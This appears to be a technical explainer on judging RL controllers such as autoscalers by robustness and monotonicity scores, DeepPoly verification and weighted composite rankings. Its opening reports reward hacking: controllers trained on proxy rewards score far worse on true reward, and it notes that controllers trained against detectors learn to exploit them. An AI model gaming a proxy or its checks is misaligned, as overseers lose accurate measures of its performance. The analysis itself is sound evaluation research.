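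| Task | Starting policy | Trained on proxy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (× 10³) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (× 10³) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |

In traffic, training on the proxy made the true penalty about 25 times as large as doing no training at all. (The "true" reward is whatever the experimenter says it is. Pan and colleagues treated the patient's costs as the true goal in the glucose task and health risk as the proxy. *Correlated Proxies* has them the other way round.)

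*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) learns a correction to the proxy reward from judgements of whether runs of the proxy-trained controller are better than runs of a reference policy. On the same three control tasks and a small gridworld, the repaired rewards produced controllers that beat the reference policy. This is the best evidence for the "fix the reward" position, but the judgements came from a simulation that used the true reward, and real people are less reliable. The repaired reward was also still a proxy, and when training continued for longer, performance held up or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually deteriorated in the glucose task.

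Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead train against the worst true reward that is consistent with the proxy. Their theorem gives a minimum for how much a new controller improves on a reference policy, which could be the controller in service. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the old controller, and g the new controller's gain in proxy reward, in standard deviations. Let D measure how differently the two controllers behave. It is 0 if they visit the same states and take the same actions equally often. Then

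$$\text{true improvement}\ \ge\ \rho\,g-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{D-g^2}$$

With a correlation of 0.7 and a gain of one standard deviation, the right-hand side is positive only while D is below about 1.96. Beyond that, a higher proxy return no longer guarantees any improvement. If the new controller does something the old one never did, the theorem gives no guarantee, because the old traces contain no information about the true reward for that behavior.

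Liu and colleagues report better worst-case scores than the method from *Correlated Proxies* achieves. But some of their trained policies still reached situations that the reference policy never reached, and the worst-case score excludes those runs. Liu and colleagues also had to choose ρ by trying several values, since there is no principled way to set it when nobody can observe the true reward.

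### Actions the controller never took

Local robustness is harder to capture with return, because it concerns what the controller would have done if its inputs had been slightly different. Suppose an autoscaler reads 70% utilisation and keeps four replicas. The trace records that reading and decision, and the reward depends on what followed, but neither shows what the autoscaler would have done at 71%.

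No reward function can capture every preference between controllers. In an example from Abel and colleagues, two policies that differ only in an unreachable state earn the same return under every possible reward. Bowling and colleagues rule out preferences between such policies, since their framework treats policies that produce the same histories as equally good. The reward hypothesis therefore doesn't cover an operator's preference for the steadier of two such controllers.

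States that never occur during testing presumably matter because they might occur later. Operators can add noise to the measurements during testing, so that the autoscaler sometimes reads 71% and the return includes the consequences. They should run such tests, but they need to know roughly how often each disturbance happens, and random noise tests only a small share of the possible inputs. With 20 measurements that can each be slightly too high or slightly too low, there are over a million combinations of extremes, and the harmful one may be rare. A check that covers every input in the region includes the harmful combination however rare it is.

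### Training on the measure

Engineers can also build robustness into training. The training program has the network at hand, so it can run it twice, once on the real state s and once on a slightly altered state s + δ, and penalise the difference between the two actions:

$$\max_{\pi}\ J(\pi)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\bigl\|\pi(s+\delta)-\pi(s)\bigr\|\Bigr]$$

Here J is the expected return, ε is the largest alteration considered, and λ sets how much return the engineers will give up for steadiness. Finding the worst δ at every step takes a lot of computation, so methods such as CAPS, which produced the smoother drone controllers, draw δ at random. This lowers the average difference, but the action can still jump in a few directions.

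The penalty for nearby states compares the action the controller took with one it didn't take, so it isn't a reward in the usual sense. The original objection can therefore still be made in an amended form, which is that no separate measure is necessary if the training objective includes everything that matters.

Adding a measure to the reward removes some of its value as a check. If a controller is steady without having been trained for steadiness, that is some evidence that it learned a sensible relation between load and replicas. When training has directly raised the steadiness score, a high score mostly shows that training worked, and the controller may be steady only at the states and noise levels used in the penalty. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), which concerns systems trained on human preferences, describes the general mechanism, known as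 Goodhart's law. A score reflects partly real quality and partly something that merely accompanies it, and optimising the score raises whichever part is easier to raise.

In an early example, *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, Li, Vasile and Belta (2016) used a score for whole runs as the training reward. The score measured how well a robot's run satisfied a written requirement. They reported that the resulting policies scored higher on this same measure than policies trained on hand-made rewards. They also had a real robot place toast, which is more independent evidence.

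If a program proves that no input within ε of a given state changes the action by more than the tolerance, the result holds however the controller was trained. Training on that property only makes the proof weaker evidence about behaviour it doesn't cover. It is therefore reasonable to train a controller for robustness and then test it at other states and with larger disturbances, while keeping at least one measure out of training. An operator who retrains until a candidate passes a measure is also optimising that measure, though more slowly.

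Keeping a measure out of training doesn't make it a good one, though. Pan and colleagues tested three detectors that compare a controller's actions with those of a trusted policy and flag the suspicious ones. They warn that a controller trained against such a detector will learn to exploit its weaknesses. All three detectors were unreliable even when no controller had been trained against them. A detector's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gets 50%. One detector scored 88.9% on a traffic task and 45.2% on the COVID task.

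## How are robustness and monotonicity measured?

In *Review of Metrics to Measure the Stability, Robustness and Resilience*, Pullum (2023) examined 248 reinforcement learning papers from 2002 to 2020 and found little agreement on how to define terms such as "robustness". Several papers used "stability" and "robustness" interchangeably. Some measured training, for example by how reward changed over time, and others measured the finished controller. Among those with a numerical measure, 41 dealt with a controller's ability to cope with changes in its operating environment, and only 20 dealt with variations in its inputs.

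VMware's robustness score measures **local robustness**, the robustness of a trained controller's individual decisions. A high score doesn't show that the service stays up when a machine fails or load triples.

### The robustness score

Take a state s and all the states that differ from it by at most ε in any feature. Chakravarthy and colleagues call a controller π locally robust at s if its action in every one of these states s* is within δ of its action at s:

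$$\|s^*-s\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\ \Longrightarrow\ \|\pi(s^*)-\pi(s)\|\le\delta$$

The left-hand side is the largest change in any single feature, so all the features may shift at once, each by up to ε. The user chooses ε and δ. The evaluator then draws a sample K of states, and the score is the share of them at which the controller is locally robust:

$$r(\pi)=\frac{\text{number of states in }K\text{ at which }\pi\text{ is locally robust}}{|K|}$$

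The definition treats ε and δ as distances, but VMware set them as percentages. For a controller with continuous actions, the team let the relevant features change by 5% in either direction and allowed the action to change by 5%. For a controller that picks from a fixed list of actions, the team used the same 5% for the features but set δ to 0, so any change of action counted as a failure. Engineers chose which features to perturb based on their knowledge of the system, and the score covers only those features.

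In *C3*, Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) added random noise of up to 5% to the delay measurements of Orca, a learned controller that limits how much data a sender may have in transit. Orca then kept that limit too low while delays were short, leaving much of the link unused. Yang and colleagues note that such noise is common, for example when a receiver delays its acknowledgements. A data centre's measurements may be more or less accurate, so an operator should set ε from the errors in its own monitoring.

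Setting ε and δ to the same percentage also assumes that a controller's action should change by no larger a percentage than its reading. If the action is proportional to the reading, a 5% change in the reading produces a 5% change in the action, which just passes. A controller that raises its memory allocation by 8% when load rises by 5% fails, even if the service needs the extra memory. Latency often climbs steeply as a service nears its capacity, so the operator may want a strong reaction there.

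With δ = 0, even a simple threshold rule fails in some states. Suppose an autoscaler adds a replica when utilisation is above 70%. At any reading between about 67% and 74%, a 5% error can carry the measurement across the threshold and change the action. Every controller that changes its action has such a boundary, so these failures don't indicate a fault in the rule, and the score depends partly on how often the sampled states lie near a boundary. The score also treats a change from four replicas to five the same as a change from four to forty. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser rule, under which a video-streaming controller with six quality levels fails only if a small disturbance moves it by three levels or more.

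Chakravarthy and colleagues draw K from the training data. They treat the traces as a collection of separate states and ignore the order of the states. The score therefore penalizes a brief wobble that the controller corrects at the next step as much as one that sets off an hour of adding and removing replicas. The sample also limits what the score can show about new conditions, because even the checked states that never appeared in training are each within 5% of one that did.

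### Checking infinitely many states

No program can try every state within ε of s one at a time. A very small network is enough to show how a proof avoids this. Its input x is utilisation as a fraction, and its output a is the share of some resource to allocate:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5),\qquad a=2h_1-h_2$$

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. At x = 0.6, h₁ is 0.4 and h₂ is 0.1, so the action is 0.7. A disturbance of up to 5% can move x anywhere between 0.57 and 0.63, and the action must then stay between 0.665 and 0.735.

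The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which carries a lowest and a highest value through each step. It puts h₁ between 0.37 and 0.43 and h₂ between 0.07 and 0.13. The lower bound on the action is then 2 × 0.37 − 0.13 = 0.61, and the upper bound is 2 × 0.43 − 0.07 = 0.79. This range extends past the tolerance on both sides, so it doesn't show whether the action stays within the tolerance.

The range is too wide because interval arithmetic treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, even though both depend on the same x, so it combines values that can't occur together. For h₁ to be 0.37, x has to be 0.57, but for h₂ to be 0.13, x has to be 0.63.

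VMware used a method called DeepPoly, which remembers. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, introduced it, and Singh is also an author of the VMware paper. For each unit of the network, DeepPoly keeps a lowest and a highest value, as before, and also a lower and an upper bound written as linear formulas in the units that came earlier. In the example, both ReLU inputs stay positive throughout the region, so h₁ is exactly x − 0.2 and h₂ is exactly x − 0.5. DeepPoly substitutes these formulas backwards until only the input is left:

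$$a=2(x-0.2)-(x-0.5)=x+0.1$$

This single calculation shows that the action lies between 0.67 and 0.73, inside the tolerance, for all of the infinitely many states x in the region.

The last step is just as easy with many inputs. Suppose substitution has produced an upper bound with weights wᵢ and a constant b, and each input may move by up to ε from its measured value x̄ᵢ. The bound is largest when every input moves in whichever direction increases it:

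$$\text{largest value}=\sum_i w_i\bar x_i+b+\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$$

*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) gives a more general form of this formula and applies the method to networks that encode data for transmission. In the small example, the single weight is 1, b is 0.1 and ε is 0.03, which again gives 0.73.

DeepPoly loses precision only when a ReLU switches on or off somewhere inside the region. Call its input v and suppose v can range from l, which is negative, to u, which is positive. The true output has a kink at zero, and DeepPoly encloses it between two straight lines:

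$$\lambda v\ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(v)\ \le\ \frac{u\,(v-l)}{u-l}$$

Here λ is 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines. Both lower lines are valid, and keeping both would give tighter results, but each substitution would then multiply the number of bounds. Singh and colleagues show that this number can grow exponentially, so they accept a looser bound to keep the calculation manageable.

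The small network has such a kink at x = 0.5. For readings from 0.475 to 0.525, DeepPoly bounds the action between 0.55 and 0.65, while the true range is 0.55 to 0.625. The undisturbed action is 0.6, so the tolerance is 0.57 to 0.63. The controller actually isn't robust here, because a reading of 0.475 produces an action of 0.55, which is below 0.57. Below x = 0.5, the action rises by two units for each unit of x, which is too steep for the 5% rule.

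If K contains only the states 0.5 and 0.6, r(π) is 50%. This network passes at every reading above about 0.52 and fails at every reading between about 0.19 and 0.52. An evaluator who drew K from busy weeks, with utilisation always above 0.55, would report 100%, while one who drew it from quiet weeks, with utilisation between 0.25 and 0.5, would report 0%. Evaluators should therefore at least score two candidates on the same K, and an operator who cares about busy periods may want a separate score for them.

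A controller with discrete actions needs a slightly different check. Its network scores each possible action, and the controller takes the one with the highest score. The evaluator has to show that the chosen action's score stays above every other score throughout the region. In the worked example from Singh and colleagues, one output lies between 1 and 5.5 and another between 0 and 2. These ranges overlap, so they aren't enough to determine which output is larger. Using DeepPoly to bound the first output minus the second gives a range of 1 to 4, so the first is always larger.

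### What a failed proof means

DeepPoly computes an **over-approximation**, a set that contains every output the controller can produce and possibly others. If the whole set is within the tolerance, every real output is too. The method is therefore sound, meaning it never certifies a controller that isn't robust, but it is incomplete because it sometimes fails to certify one that is.

An autoscaler that responds to whichever is higher, processor or memory utilisation, can trigger such a failure. Let the action be 0.1 plus the larger of the two readings, x and y, and let both be 0.6. The action is 0.7, and under a 5% disturbance it never leaves the range 0.67 to 0.73, so the controller is robust. A network can compute this as 0.1 + y + ReLU(x − y). The ReLU's input now runs from −0.06 to 0.06, so DeepPoly has to use its straight lines, and its upper bound on the action is

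$$0.1+y+\tfrac12(x-y)+0.03=0.13+\tfrac12(x+y)\le 0.76$$

The tolerance ends at 0.735, so the proof fails.

Engineers can't avoid this entirely by building the network another way. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, prove that no finite ReLU network for the maximum of two inputs gets exact bounds on every region from DeepPoly, or from any method that encloses each ReLU separately. This is odd, because the exact range is very easy to find by other means. The maximum never falls when either input rises, so running the network once with both inputs at their lowest and once with both at their highest gives the exact answer. (The evaluator would first have to know that the network is monotone.)

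The usual remedy is to cut the region into smaller pieces and prove the property for each one. In the autoscaler example, halving the range of each input once lowers the worst upper bound from 0.76 to 0.745. A second halving lowers it to 0.7375, and a third to about 0.734, which is enough. Branch-and-bound verifiers automate this process. They are complete, meaning that they can prove or disprove any such property given enough time, but the number of pieces can grow very quickly when there are many inputs.

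VMware's check uses DeepPoly, and its description mentions no such splitting, so an unproven state presumably counts as a failure. If so, the reported r(π) is at most the true share of K at which the controller is robust. This is cautious when judging one controller, but it can mislead an operator who compares two. A candidate may score lower because its network is harder to analyse, even though it is robust at all the same states.

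Chakravarthy and colleagues reject the alternative of testing a finite sample of disturbed states around s. Like random noise in a test run, such a sample can miss the harmful disturbance, so it can't prove robustness. But a single disturbed state with an action outside the tolerance is a **counterexample** that disproves robustness, which is more conclusive than a failed proof.

The two methods therefore work better together. Suppose DeepPoly certifies 90 of 100 states, sampling finds counterexamples at 4, and the other 6 remain undecided. The true share of states that satisfy the property is then between 90% and 96%. Zangooei and colleagues report their checks this way, as safe, unsafe or unknown, so readers can see how much of a poor result comes from the verifier running out of time.

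VMware may not have needed to settle for an incomplete method. The team rejected complete methods because they required too much computation, and described DeepPoly as the most precise and scalable verifier then available. But more precise methods already existed, and the branch-and-bound tool Alpha-Beta-CROWN won the annual verification competition from 2021 to 2023. In *Towards Verifying Monotonicity and Robustness Properties for Domain-Specific DRL Algorithms*, Zangooei, Tahmasbi Arashloo and Boutaba (2023) tried an exact solver on a controller that allocates radio capacity. It took 0.87 seconds on a network with two hidden layers of 32 units each, though larger networks could take hours. VMware doesn't give the size of its networks, so it is unclear whether an exact solver would have been practical for them. DeepPoly is still a reasonable place to start, and *Automatic Tensor-level Execution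 of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as one of the most widely used tools of its type.

An evaluator can also measure how far the computed range of outputs lies from the range the property allows, as Yang and colleagues do, rather than record only a pass or a fail for each proof. By that measure, the autoscaler that missed its proof by 0.025 would look much better than one whose action could swing from 0.1 to 0.9, whereas r(π) gives both a zero for that state.

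### The monotonicity score

In papers on training, "monotonic improvement" usually means that return never falls from one policy update to the next. VMware uses "monotonicity" to describe how the finished controller's actions move, up or down, as a chosen input rises. A controller whose return climbed steadily throughout training may still remove replicas when load goes up.

Chakravarthy and colleagues start from traces here too, but this time they keep the order of the states. The user picks one or more features, such as utilisation, and the evaluator keeps only the traces in which those features never fall. These are the ordered traces. The controller passes an ordered trace if its actions never move in the wrong direction, and the basic score is the share of ordered traces that it passes:

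$$m(\pi)=\frac{\text{number of ordered traces on which the action never moves the wrong way}}{\text{number of ordered traces}}$$

Suppose an autoscaler should add replicas as utilisation rises. On a trace with readings of 50%, 60% and 75%, it runs 3, 4 and 4 replicas, which passes because staying level is allowed. On a trace with readings of 40%, 55% and 70%, it runs 3, 4 and 3, which fails because the count drops while utilisation is rising. A third trace, with readings of 60%, 50% and 70%, doesn't count because utilisation falls partway through. One of the two eligible traces passes, so the score is 50%.

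Ordered traces may be hard to find because real load fluctuates. Five readings in random order would rise throughout in only about one of every 120 traces. Load usually changes gradually, so short rises are much more common than that, but a trace that rises for an hour without a dip is still unusual. The score can therefore depend on a small, unrepresentative part of the data. VMware's paper doesn't report how many ordered traces its tests included or how long they were.

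Trace length affects the score because one wrong move fails a whole trace. If a controller moves the wrong way in 1% of steps, and these errors are independent, it will pass about 91% of traces with ten states but only about 61% of traces with fifty. Scores from traces of different lengths therefore aren't comparable. Counting individual steps would avoid the problem.

Features that the user didn't choose also change during a trace. Suppose the state includes the number of replicas that are still starting up. At 70% utilisation the controller requests three more, and at 80% it requests one because three are already starting up. This is sensible, but the requested number fell while utilisation rose, so the trace fails the monotonicity check.

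The 2023 paper by Zangooei and colleagues avoids this by comparing pairs of states that differ in a single feature. Their 2026 paper adds a limit εᵢ on how far the feature rises and a tolerance d for small moves the wrong way. An increasing controller then has to satisfy

$$\pi(x)-\pi(x+s)\le d$$

for every state x in a chosen range, where s raises feature i by at most εᵢ and leaves the others alone. This isolates the effect of one measurement, but some of the pairs may never occur in practice. Utilisation rarely rises while latency and throughput stay exactly the same, so a controller can fail the test in a state that the live system can't reach.

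### From points to intervals

An ordered trace contains only a few readings, and the action might decrease between two of them. To cover the gaps, Chakravarthy and colleagues replace the readings f₁ ≤ f₂ ≤ f₃ with the intervals [f₁, f₂] and [f₂, f₃], and so on. DeepPoly then computes a range of possible actions for each interval. The score is calculated as before, except that a trace now passes if these ranges rise from one interval to the next.

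The paper's appendix uses three different tests for whether a range [L₂, U₂] has risen above the previous one, [L₁, U₁]. Under its definition of monotonicity, an increasing controller passes if either bound rises or stays level (L₁ ≤ L₂ or U₁ ≤ U₂). Under its explanation of the computation, the whole first range must lie at or below the second (U₁ ≤ L₂). In an illustration elsewhere in the appendix, a rise in both bounds counts as proof.

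The first test can pass a controller whose action falls as load rises. Suppose the actions at three rising load readings are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3, and the action changes linearly between them. Its range is [0.2, 0.7] over the first interval and [0.3, 0.7] over the second. The controller passes because the lower bound rises from 0.2 to 0.3, even though the action falls from 0.7 to 0.3 over the second interval. Loose bounds from DeepPoly don't cause this error, because both ranges are exact.

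The strict test catches this fall, but it can also reject a controller whose action rises. Neighbouring intervals share an end point, f₂, so the action at f₂ belongs to both ranges. U₁ can't be below that action and L₂ can't be above it, so U₁ ≤ L₂ holds only if both bounds equal the action at f₂. A steadily rising controller meets this condition when the ranges are exact, but fails it if either bound is even slightly loose. The table compares the falling controller with one whose action rises from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.6, where the computed bounds are too wide by 0.01 on each side.

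| Test for two neighbouring ranges | Falling: [0.2, 0.7], then [0.3, 0.7] | Rising: [0.19, 0.41], then [0.39, 0.61] |
|---|---|---|
| Either bound rises or stays level | Pass | Pass |
| Both bounds rise or stay level | Pass | Pass |
| First upper bound is no higher than second lower bound | Fail | Fail |

None of the three tests distinguishes between the two controllers. The difficulty is milder for discrete actions, because a small error in the scores often doesn't change the set of possible actions. But a controller whose output falls can still pass the first test. For example, if the numbers of replicas are 2, 7 and 3, the lower bound still rises.

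The appendix also treats a controller as proven not monotone if U₂ is below L₁. This can never happen when the intervals share the end point f₂, because the action at f₂ is at least L₁ and at most U₂. The interval method can therefore fail to prove monotonicity but can't refute it. The original version, which uses only the actions at the recorded readings, does refute it, because the action falls from 0.7 to 0.3.

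The formula for the last interval of each trace also has a small problem. The interval should run from the final reading fₙ to some higher value, but the formula sets that value to the smaller of fₙ and 95% of the largest reading in training, which can't be higher than fₙ. The intended value may be the larger of the two. An evaluator who wants to reproduce the score has to guess this and which of the tests produced the published figures.

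It is better to bound the change in the action directly, much as DeepPoly compared two outputs by subtracting one from the other. Zangooei and colleagues do something similar with two copies of the controller, giving x to one and x + s to the other. For the small network between 0.57 and 0.63, the difference between the two actions is (x + s + 0.1) − (x + 0.1) = s. If s is zero or positive, so is the difference, which means the action can't fall as x increases there. An evaluator can run this check between each pair of neighbouring readings. Running the controller at the readings themselves also finds the obvious failures with very little computation.

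### When a good controller should fail

A controller that never changes its action scores perfectly on both measures, as it does on smoothness. Zangooei and colleagues therefore recommend these properties as safety checks on controllers that already earn good rewards.

Monotonicity is sometimes the wrong requirement. Many autoscalers wait before they scale down, in case a spike in load returns. Suppose an autoscaler runs eight replicas when load reaches 90%, and keeps all eight for five minutes after load drops to 30%. During those five minutes load rises to 40%, and when the wait ends the autoscaler drops to five replicas. The number of replicas has fallen while load was rising, as the engineers intended. The evaluator can avoid a false alarm by comparing only states that are the same amount of time after the spike.

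Monotonicity may need exceptions when a controller sees a history of measurements. Zangooei and colleagues describe a controller that sets a sending rate from the last several bandwidth measurements. Normally, lower bandwidth should mean a lower rate. But if bandwidth has been climbing and only the latest measurement is lower, the controller may reasonably treat the drop as temporary. Zangooei and colleagues therefore don't require monotonicity for histories with a rising trend. An evaluator has to write such exceptions before looking at the results, because otherwise it is easy to excuse every failure as a special case.

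Some features and actions have no natural order. If a controller chooses which of ten machines should host a new service, the machines may be numbered from 1 to 10, but the numbers are only labels. A program would still calculate a monotonicity score from them, and the score would change if someone renumbered the machines. Chakravarthy and colleagues accept that monotonicity doesn't suit every controller and advise users to order states only by features that have a meaningful order.

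Even when a feature has an obvious order, the correct action may not always change in the same direction as the feature. Low processor utilisation usually means that a service has spare replicas, but it can also mean that every replica is waiting for a failed database. A controller that removed replicas in both cases would pass the monotonicity test, while one that used the error rate to recognise the database failure and kept the replicas could fail it on a trace that moves from one situation to the other.

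## How are the measures combined, and how stable is the resulting ranking?

An operator who has a reward, a robustness score and a monotonicity score for each candidate still has to choose one candidate. Chakravarthy and colleagues propose a **composite score**, a single number that combines return with other measures in order to rank controllers. Theirs is a weighted sum:

$$\text{score}(\pi)=\alpha\,w(\pi)+\beta\,r(\pi)+\gamma\,m(\pi)$$

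Here w(π) is the controller's reward on the test data, and r(π) and m(π) are its robustness and monotonicity scores. The operator chooses the weights α, β and γ. Chakravarthy and colleagues advise giving reward the highest weight and using the other two to break ties between high-performing controllers. Operators can add terms for other properties in the same way.

The weights set how much of a gain in one measure offsets a loss in another. If α is 1 and γ is 0.1, one extra percentage point of monotonicity offsets 0.1 points of lost reward. The same rate applies to every pair of candidates, whether or not their rewards are close, so monotonicity does more than break ties. A controller that is 20 percentage points more monotone could score almost 2 points lower on reward and still rank higher.

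Chakravarthy and colleagues also suggest using the scores for diagnosis. A controller with high reward but low robustness or monotonicity may be making aggressive decisions to raise its reward, and they recommend retraining it from different starting values. The operator has to check the three scores separately to notice this pattern, since the total can be high even when one score is low.

### The two VMware experiments

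Chakravarthy and colleagues presented the proposal and two small experiments at a 2022 workshop on deploying and monitoring machine learning systems. All the controllers choose from a fixed list of actions, and VMware trained them only to maximise reward. The robustness scores in both tables are for disturbances of up to 5%.

For the first experiment, the team trained four controllers about a week apart while workloads were stable.

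| Controller (stable load) | Reward | Robustness (%) | Monotonicity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 131.5 | 99.0 | 88.1 |
| 2 | 132.1 | 98.6 | 87.2 |
| 3 | 131.8 | 98.0 | 86.1 |
| 4 | 131.9 | 99.0 | 94.1 |

They preferred controller 4, whose reward is only 0.2 points below the best and whose monotonicity is 6 points above the next highest. They also recalculated robustness for larger values of ε, the disturbance size, and plotted a curve for each controller. The four curves are close together at 5%. At larger disturbances, controller 4 scores clearly higher than the others, including controller 1, which has the same score at 5%.

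For the second experiment, the team trained five controllers at the same time under different workloads.

| Controller (variable load) | Reward | Robustness (%) | Monotonicity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132.1 | 98.6 | 87.2 |
| 2 | 123.2 | 98.1 | 88.9 |
| 3 | 134.4 | 96.1 | 83.6 |
| 4 | 127.7 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 5 | 133.8 | 96.1 | 86.3 |

This time they first discarded controllers 2 and 4, whose rewards were much lower. One of these was the most monotone of the five. They judged the other three to be similar at 5% and then looked at the curves. Controllers 3 and 5 have the highest rewards but become unstable as ε grows, so they called controller 1 the clear winner, even though its reward is 1.7% lower than controller 3's.

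Chakravarthy and colleagues report no weights or composite scores for either experiment, and their reasons for the two choices don't depend on any. They relied on the robustness curves both times, whereas the formula uses robustness at a single value of ε. If an operator put a larger ε into the formula, the controllers' robustness scores would differ more, so robustness would influence the ranking more even with the same β.

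DeepPoly's bounds usually become looser as the region grows, so a falling curve can reflect failed proofs as well as real changes of action. Also, if a data centre's measurements are accurate to within 5%, it isn't obvious why the operator should care what happens at 20%.

The evidence has larger gaps. The controllers ran only on simulated data, and the paper doesn't show how any of them performed after deployment. It also includes no measure of uncertainty. If the monotonicity scores rest on 100 independent ordered traces, controller 4's 6-point lead over controller 1 under stable load could be chance. With 1,000 traces, a lead that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. It is also unclear whether the five controllers in the second experiment all ran on the same test workloads. If they didn't, some may have lower rewards because their tests were harder.

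Controller 2 in the first experiment and controller 1 in the second have identical figures on all three measures, so they may be the same network. If so, the clear winner of the second experiment had already ranked below another candidate in the first. An operator who kept candidates from earlier rounds, as VMware considered doing, would still have had that better candidate.

### Which weights produce which winner

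The two tables contain enough information to work out what the formula would have chosen. The scores in the rest of this section are arithmetic from the published tables, not results that Chakravarthy and colleagues report. To keep the calculation simple, set α = 1 and give robustness and monotonicity the same weight t:

$$\text{score}(\pi)=w(\pi)+t\,\bigl(r(\pi)+m(\pi)\bigr)$$

Under stable load, controller 4, the team's choice, ranks first whenever t, the weight on robustness and monotonicity, is above about 0.03. It is at least as good as controllers 1 and 3 on every measure, so it never ranks below them. Controller 2 has 0.2 more points of reward, but its robustness and monotonicity scores total 7.3 points less, so controller 4 overtakes it once t exceeds 0.2 ÷ 7.3, or about 0.03.

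Under variable load the winner keeps changing.

| Controller (variable load) | t = 0.1 | t = 0.3 | t = 0.55 | t = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150.7 | 187.8 | **234.3** | 262.2 |
| 2 | 141.9 | 179.3 | 226.1 | 254.1 |
| 3 | **152.4** | 188.3 | 233.2 | 260.2 |
| 4 | 147.1 | 185.8 | 234.2 | **263.2** |
| 5 | 152.0 | **188.5** | 234.1 | 261.5 |

Controller 3 wins when t is below 0.22, and controller 5 wins between 0.22 and 0.50. Controller 1, the team's choice, wins only between 0.50 and 0.56, and controller 4 wins above 0.56. All four can win with t below 1, so the advice to give reward the highest weight doesn't determine which one wins.

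Controller 1's lead is also fragile, at most 0.15 points for any value of t. If its reward had been 0.2 points lower, it wouldn't have won at any t, and a difference that small could easily come from the choice of test traces.

Giving the two properties different weights shows that the case for controller 1 depends on the operator valuing robustness quite highly. With no weight on monotonicity, controller 3 wins until β reaches 0.92, and controller 1 wins from then on. With no weight on robustness, controller 1 never wins. As γ increases, the winner changes from controller 3 to controller 5, and then to controller 4 once γ passes about 0.64.

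The weights matter so much here because the measures conflict. In nine of the ten possible pairs of the five controllers, the controller with the higher reward has the lower monotonicity; the exception is controllers 2 and 4. Under stable load, by contrast, controller 4 is best or equal best on both properties and nearly best on reward.

No set of positive weights ranks controller 2 first under variable load. An average of 70% controller 1 and 30% controller 4 has a reward of 130.8, a robustness of 98.3 and a monotonicity of 89.8, all higher than controller 2's. The average therefore scores higher than controller 2 at any such weights, so at least one of controllers 1 and 4 must too.

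### Units and rescaling

A measure's influence on the ranking depends on both its weight and how much the candidates differ on it, so reward can have the largest weight without having the most influence. Under stable load, the four candidates' rewards span 0.6 points, while their monotonicity scores span 8. With weights of α = 1 on reward and γ = 0.1 on monotonicity, monotonicity can shift the gap between two candidates' combined scores by up to 0.8 points, more than the whole spread in reward.

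The thresholds for t above also depend on the units of robustness and monotonicity, which Chakravarthy and colleagues define as ratios between 0 and 1 but print as percentages. Those thresholds apply to percentages. With ratios they are 100 times as large, so controller 4 needs a t of about 2.7 to win under stable load, and controller 1 needs at least 50 under variable load. An operator who used ratios and kept every weight at or below α would get the controller with the highest reward. That would be controller 2 in the first experiment and controller 3 in the second, neither of which the team preferred.

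The reward has the same problem. Multiplying a reward function by ten doesn't change which policy is best, but it makes every threshold for t ten times as large. A weight taken from another system is therefore meaningless without the units of that system's reward.

An obvious remedy is to rescale each measure so that the worst candidate gets 0 and the best gets 1:

$$x'=\frac{x-x_{\min}}{x_{\max}-x_{\min}}$$

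With equal weights on the rescaled measures, controller 4 wins easily under stable load. Under variable load, controller 1 narrowly beats controller 4, but their order reverses if controller 3 is removed.

| Candidate set (variable load) | Controller | Reward | Robustness | Monotonicity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 1 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| All five | 4 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
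| Without controller 3 | 1 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| Without controller 3 | 4 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

This is called **rank reversal**. Controllers 1 and 4 have not changed. Controller 3 had the lowest monotonicity, 83.6%, and without it the bottom of the scale rises to 86.3%. Controller 1's 87.2% is then close to the bottom, so its rescaled score falls from 0.29 to 0.09. Controller 3 has the lowest average of the five, 0.33, yet including or removing it changes which controller ranks first. An engineer could therefore get a preferred result by choosing whether to include a poor candidate.

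Rescaling can also magnify noise. Under stable load it stretches a reward gap of 0.6 points to the full range from 0 to 1, just as it does the 11.2-point gap under variable load. Fixed end points avoid both problems. For example, the operator could assign 0 to the reward that the existing threshold rule earns and 1 to the reward needed to meet a stated cost target. Adding or removing candidates then can't reverse the order of the others. The end points do act as weights, since a narrower range makes each point of reward count for more, but the operator can choose them before seeing the candidates.

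### A controller that never changes its action

At t = 0.55, an autoscaler that always runs five replicas has perfect robustness and monotonicity scores, which add 110 points to its total. Controller 1's scores on these two measures add 102.2 points to its reward of 132.1, for a total of 234.3. The constant controller therefore beats Controller 1 if its reward is above about 124.3.

That is a low bar, since every candidate under variable load except controller 2 has a higher reward than 124.3. Nobody has published the reward a constant controller would get on VMware's simulator, so it might fall far short of that figure. But under the same weights that favour the team's choice, an autoscaler that ignores load could win with 7.8 fewer points of reward.

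Smaller weights reduce the problem. At t = 0.1, controller 3 leads, and a constant controller would need a reward above 132.4 to beat it, only 2 points below controller 3's own reward. If there are few possible actions, an operator can also easily test for the problem by running each action as a fixed policy on the test traces and including it in the ranking. If a fixed policy ranks first, either the weights are wrong or the service doesn't need a learned controller.

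### Other ways to combine the scores

A weighted sum lets a high score on one measure compensate for a low score on another. Some combination rules limit or prevent this, and the table applies several of them to the published figures.

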